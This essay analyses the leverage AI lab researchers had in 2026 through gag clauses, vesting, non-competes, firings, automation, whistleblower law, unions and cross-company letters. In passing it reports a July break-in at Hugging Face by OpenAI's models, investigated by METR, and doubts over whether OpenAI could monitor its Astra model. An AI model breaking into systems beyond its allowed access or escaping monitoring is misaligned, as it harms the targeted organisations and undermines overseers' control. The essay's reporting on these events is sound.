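Google gave way in stages. In early November 2026 an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who criticised the company after leaving. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) adds that new recruits would no longer face restrictions after they left, but existing contracts did not change. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December the company was looking to amend those too. Amending them matters because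 Google could go back on a promise not to enforce the clause, but couldn't put the clause back into a contract without the employee's agreement.

This is one of the clearest victories for AI workers in 2026, and it took about two weeks. It also required little of Google, which gave up no business.

Unvested shares also discourage people from leaving. Suppose a researcher receives $8 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. Quitting after one year means giving up $6 million, or $18 million if the share price has tripled. If the shares vest over two years instead, quitting after one year costs $4 million, or $12 million at the higher price. Curi reports that labs now attract top researchers with favourable vesting schedules and loose rules about what they can post online. Both perks make it easier to resign in protest, so competition for talent has increased these researchers' leverage,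 though the labs probably didn't intend this.

### Non-competes and notice periods

Nearly all non-compete agreements have been unenforceable in California since 1872, and most workers there can quit without notice. Jan Leike could therefore resign from OpenAI and join Anthropic in the same month.

In Britain, courts will enforce a non-compete if it goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect something like trade secrets. Contracts for senior staff also often require several months' notice, which the employer can make them spend at home on full pay. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had kept some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year while still paying them. Google said it used non-competes selectively. In 2023 the British government proposed limiting non-competes to three months, but it left office the next year without passing the limit.

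A paid non-compete makes a move to a rival less damaging to the old employer. In the earlier example, a researcher was worth $5 million a year more than they cost, so a move between labs set the old lab back $10 million relative to the new one. If the researcher can't work for the rival during the first year, the old lab loses the $5 million and pays perhaps $1 million in salary, but the rival gains nothing. The old lab's relative loss that year falls to $6 million.

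Non-competes mainly obstruct moves like Leike's, from one lab to a more cautious competitor, and those are the moves that reward a lab for being cautious. They usually don't stop people from joining a nonprofit or leaving the industry.

### Dismissal

On 16 April 2024, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against the company's Project Nimbus contract, and police arrested nine of them. Google kept the contract and fired about 50 people, 28 of them the next day. It said all of them had taken part in disruptive activity and some had blocked colleagues from working. No Tech for Apartheid, which organised the sit-ins, said Google had also fired people who hadn't taken part.

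Threatening to resign gives workers little leverage if the company is willing to dismiss them. Google evidently thought it could manage without these 50 workers, few of whom seem to have been scarce AI researchers.

OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, which became public on 1 October 2026, is more surprising because such people are hard to replace. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes.

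OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several policy violations, but it didn't disclose the details. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI told her it fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

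In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns to the news site The Information about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and said current employees had become afraid to speak.

These accounts don't establish that OpenAI was punishing dissent. Wang's case, as she describes it, had nothing to do with METR, and a company with dangerous models needs to trust its staff with secrets. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed the details, so other employees can't easily tell what is allowed. If a researcher with $6 million in unvested shares thinks that raising a concern adds a 3% chance of being fired, speaking up has an expected cost of $180,000. Some employees will keep quiet even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals.

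### Layoffs

When Google employees protested against Maven, technology companies were hiring quickly. In November 2022 Meta announced 11,000 job cuts, and two months later Google announced 12,000. In 2026 Meta sent layoff notices to another 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026).

Laura Nolan thinks layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers' leverage and made it harder for them to organise. When thousands of engineers are looking for work, an engineer who resigns has worse alternatives and is easier to replace. Fear of layoffs also changes what workers campaign about. The Google petition that ABC7 San Francisco describes had more than four times as many signatures as the letter against the Pentagon deal a few months earlier.

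AI researchers are in a very different position. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs for years and that its human resources team worries more about people leaving. Layoffs elsewhere in the industry therefore do little to weaken a Gemini specialist's threat to quit, but they make it harder for the specialist to gather thousands of supporters from the rest of the company, as the Maven protesters did.

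### If AI does more of the research

Automation could weaken AI researchers' leverage, as layoffs have weakened that of other engineers. A firm that needs fewer people can fill a larger share of its jobs with people who don't mind its conduct, so the pressure on it falls faster than the number of staff.

The table uses the earlier example of a town with 100 suitable workers. Forty don't mind the firm's harmful business, and the other 60 each want between $1,000 and $60,000 extra to work there.

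| Workers the firm needs | Extra pay for each | Total extra cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | $20,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 54 | $14,000 | $756,000 |
| 48 | $8,000 | $384,000 |
| 40 | $0 | $0 |

If AI takes over a fifth of the work, the firm needs 48 workers instead of 60, and the cost of its staff's objections falls by about two-thirds. If AI takes over a third of the work, that cost falls to zero.

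OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%.

This doesn't mean OpenAI can do without 46% of its researchers, because people still choose which tasks to hand over, explain them and check the results. Suppose tasks of this length take up half of a researcher's time, agents complete 46% of them, and explaining and checking all of them takes a tenth of the time that doing them would. The researcher then saves 18% of the working week. A lab with 100 researchers could do the same work with 82, or keep all 100 and do 22% more.

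So far the labs seem to have chosen to do more. Zeki Data's growth figures for OpenAI and Anthropic were very high. They are averages since 2022 and could hide a recent slowdown, but in October Curi still described the best researchers as in extraordinarily short supply. A Google DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan in May that automation was already reducing headcounts across the industry and making protest harder. That may be true of software engineers generally, but there is little sign of it among the people who develop frontier models.

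For a time, automation may give the remaining researchers more leverage, because each vacancy could cost the lab more. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices, or about $550,000 over 230 working days. If a researcher's work is worth $2 million a year without AI and $6 million with it, leaving the post empty for six months costs the lab $3 million instead of $1 million.

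But this helps only people whose judgement is hard to replace. If a colleague can direct the same agents just as well, the company can quickly replace someone who leaves. Managers can also choose a smaller research staff more carefully, so the few people with great leverage may be those least inclined to use it against the company.

Workers in some jobs will also lose their leverage before others. Liguori told Steinhorn that labs couldn't withstand a strike, because systems such as Gemini and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. On those figures, a strike by the people who keep ChatGPT running would be much harder to withstand than one by the people who monitor training.

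DeepMind's union supporters told Steinhorn that researchers should organise now, before companies can claim that AI could replace them.

### Whistleblower laws

Legal rights can protect workers even after the talent shortage that helped win those rights has ended. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting serious dangers. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its response.

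The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and managers with the power to act. It doesn't list newspapers or outside evaluators, so a researcher who told METR more than the company allowed probably couldn't rely on it. It also would have been of little use to most of the people who resigned in 2026. For example, Liguori objected to military contracts that may well be lawful, and Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety.

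In Britain, a gag clause can't legally prevent workers from disclosing crimes or dangers to health and safety through legally protected channels. That would help an engineer who reported a concealed accident to a regulator. But an engineer who says in an interview that Google shouldn't work with the Pentagon is giving an opinion, so the clause could still apply.

It is too early to tell how much SB 53 has helped. California's attorney general is due to publish the first summary of employees' reports in 2027.

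### Unions

Only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% in other occupations, according to official figures that Steinhorn quotes. High pay and company stock have given most of them little reason to join.

DeepMind could become an important exception. Its London staff will soon vote on whether a union should negotiate for 1,200 of them. The campaign arose largely from concern about Israel's use of Google's technology in Gaza, and the organisers want a right to refuse some projects on ethical grounds. They have benefited from a change in British law that gave unions access to workplaces. Stan (2026) reports in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* that Google is letting another group of organisers, from the Prospect union, recruit in its UK offices.

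DeepMind's managers argue that the union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holidays, not over which contracts staff work on. They have a strong case if the union gains recognition through the legal procedure, which guarantees bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. The union would need enough leverage to make Google agree to discuss anything else.

A right to refuse would also not stop a project by itself, because managers could give the work to engineers who don't object. The union would have to strike over the project, and British law protects strikes only in disputes about employment matters, such as working conditions. A strike for the right to refuse military work would probably be easier to defend legally than one to make Google cancel a contract.

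A union's main advantage is that it lets workers withhold their work together without giving up their jobs. Someone who resigns from DeepMind can pressure the company only once, but a union can threaten a strike whenever a new contract comes up.

Employees told Steinhorn, who writes for a pro-worker newsletter, that managers had been "timid" in opposing the campaign since Liguori spoke out. As of 1 December, the union had won no agreement on military work. One DeepMind employee said, second-hand, that some people at Anthropic were also becoming interested in organising, partly because they worried about power becoming too concentrated in the company.

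### Joint letters and outside evaluators

If every lab accepts the same contract, an objector has no better employer to move to. Letters signed by workers across companies partly solve this problem by putting pressure on all the possible employers at once. They can also protect the signers, since a company will find it awkward to punish its staff for a statement that its competitors' researchers have also signed.

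In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously. SB 53 later required large labs to have an anonymous internal channel, though nobody has shown that the letter led to this requirement. The cross-company letters of 2026 had mixed results. Google and OpenAI both signed Pentagon deals despite a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Several labs backed the petition to pace AI development, but it contained no direct requests to them.

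Curi reports that researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach an agreement with the Pentagon after the two clashed. A company negotiating with the government now has to consider whether its top scientists will accept the result, which gives those scientists some influence even when they publish nothing.

Researchers who leave a company can use what they know at an outside evaluator, as Joe Benton and Josh Engels did at METR. METR's detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, published in late August, gave the public an account that didn't come from OpenAI alone. Jobs at evaluators make leaving more attractive, but an evaluator can employ only a small share of the people who might want to leave.

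Evaluators also depend on the labs for access. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired feared that it would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what outside auditors could see. If OpenAI did either, people who left to work for an evaluator would have a job but much less power to check their former employer.
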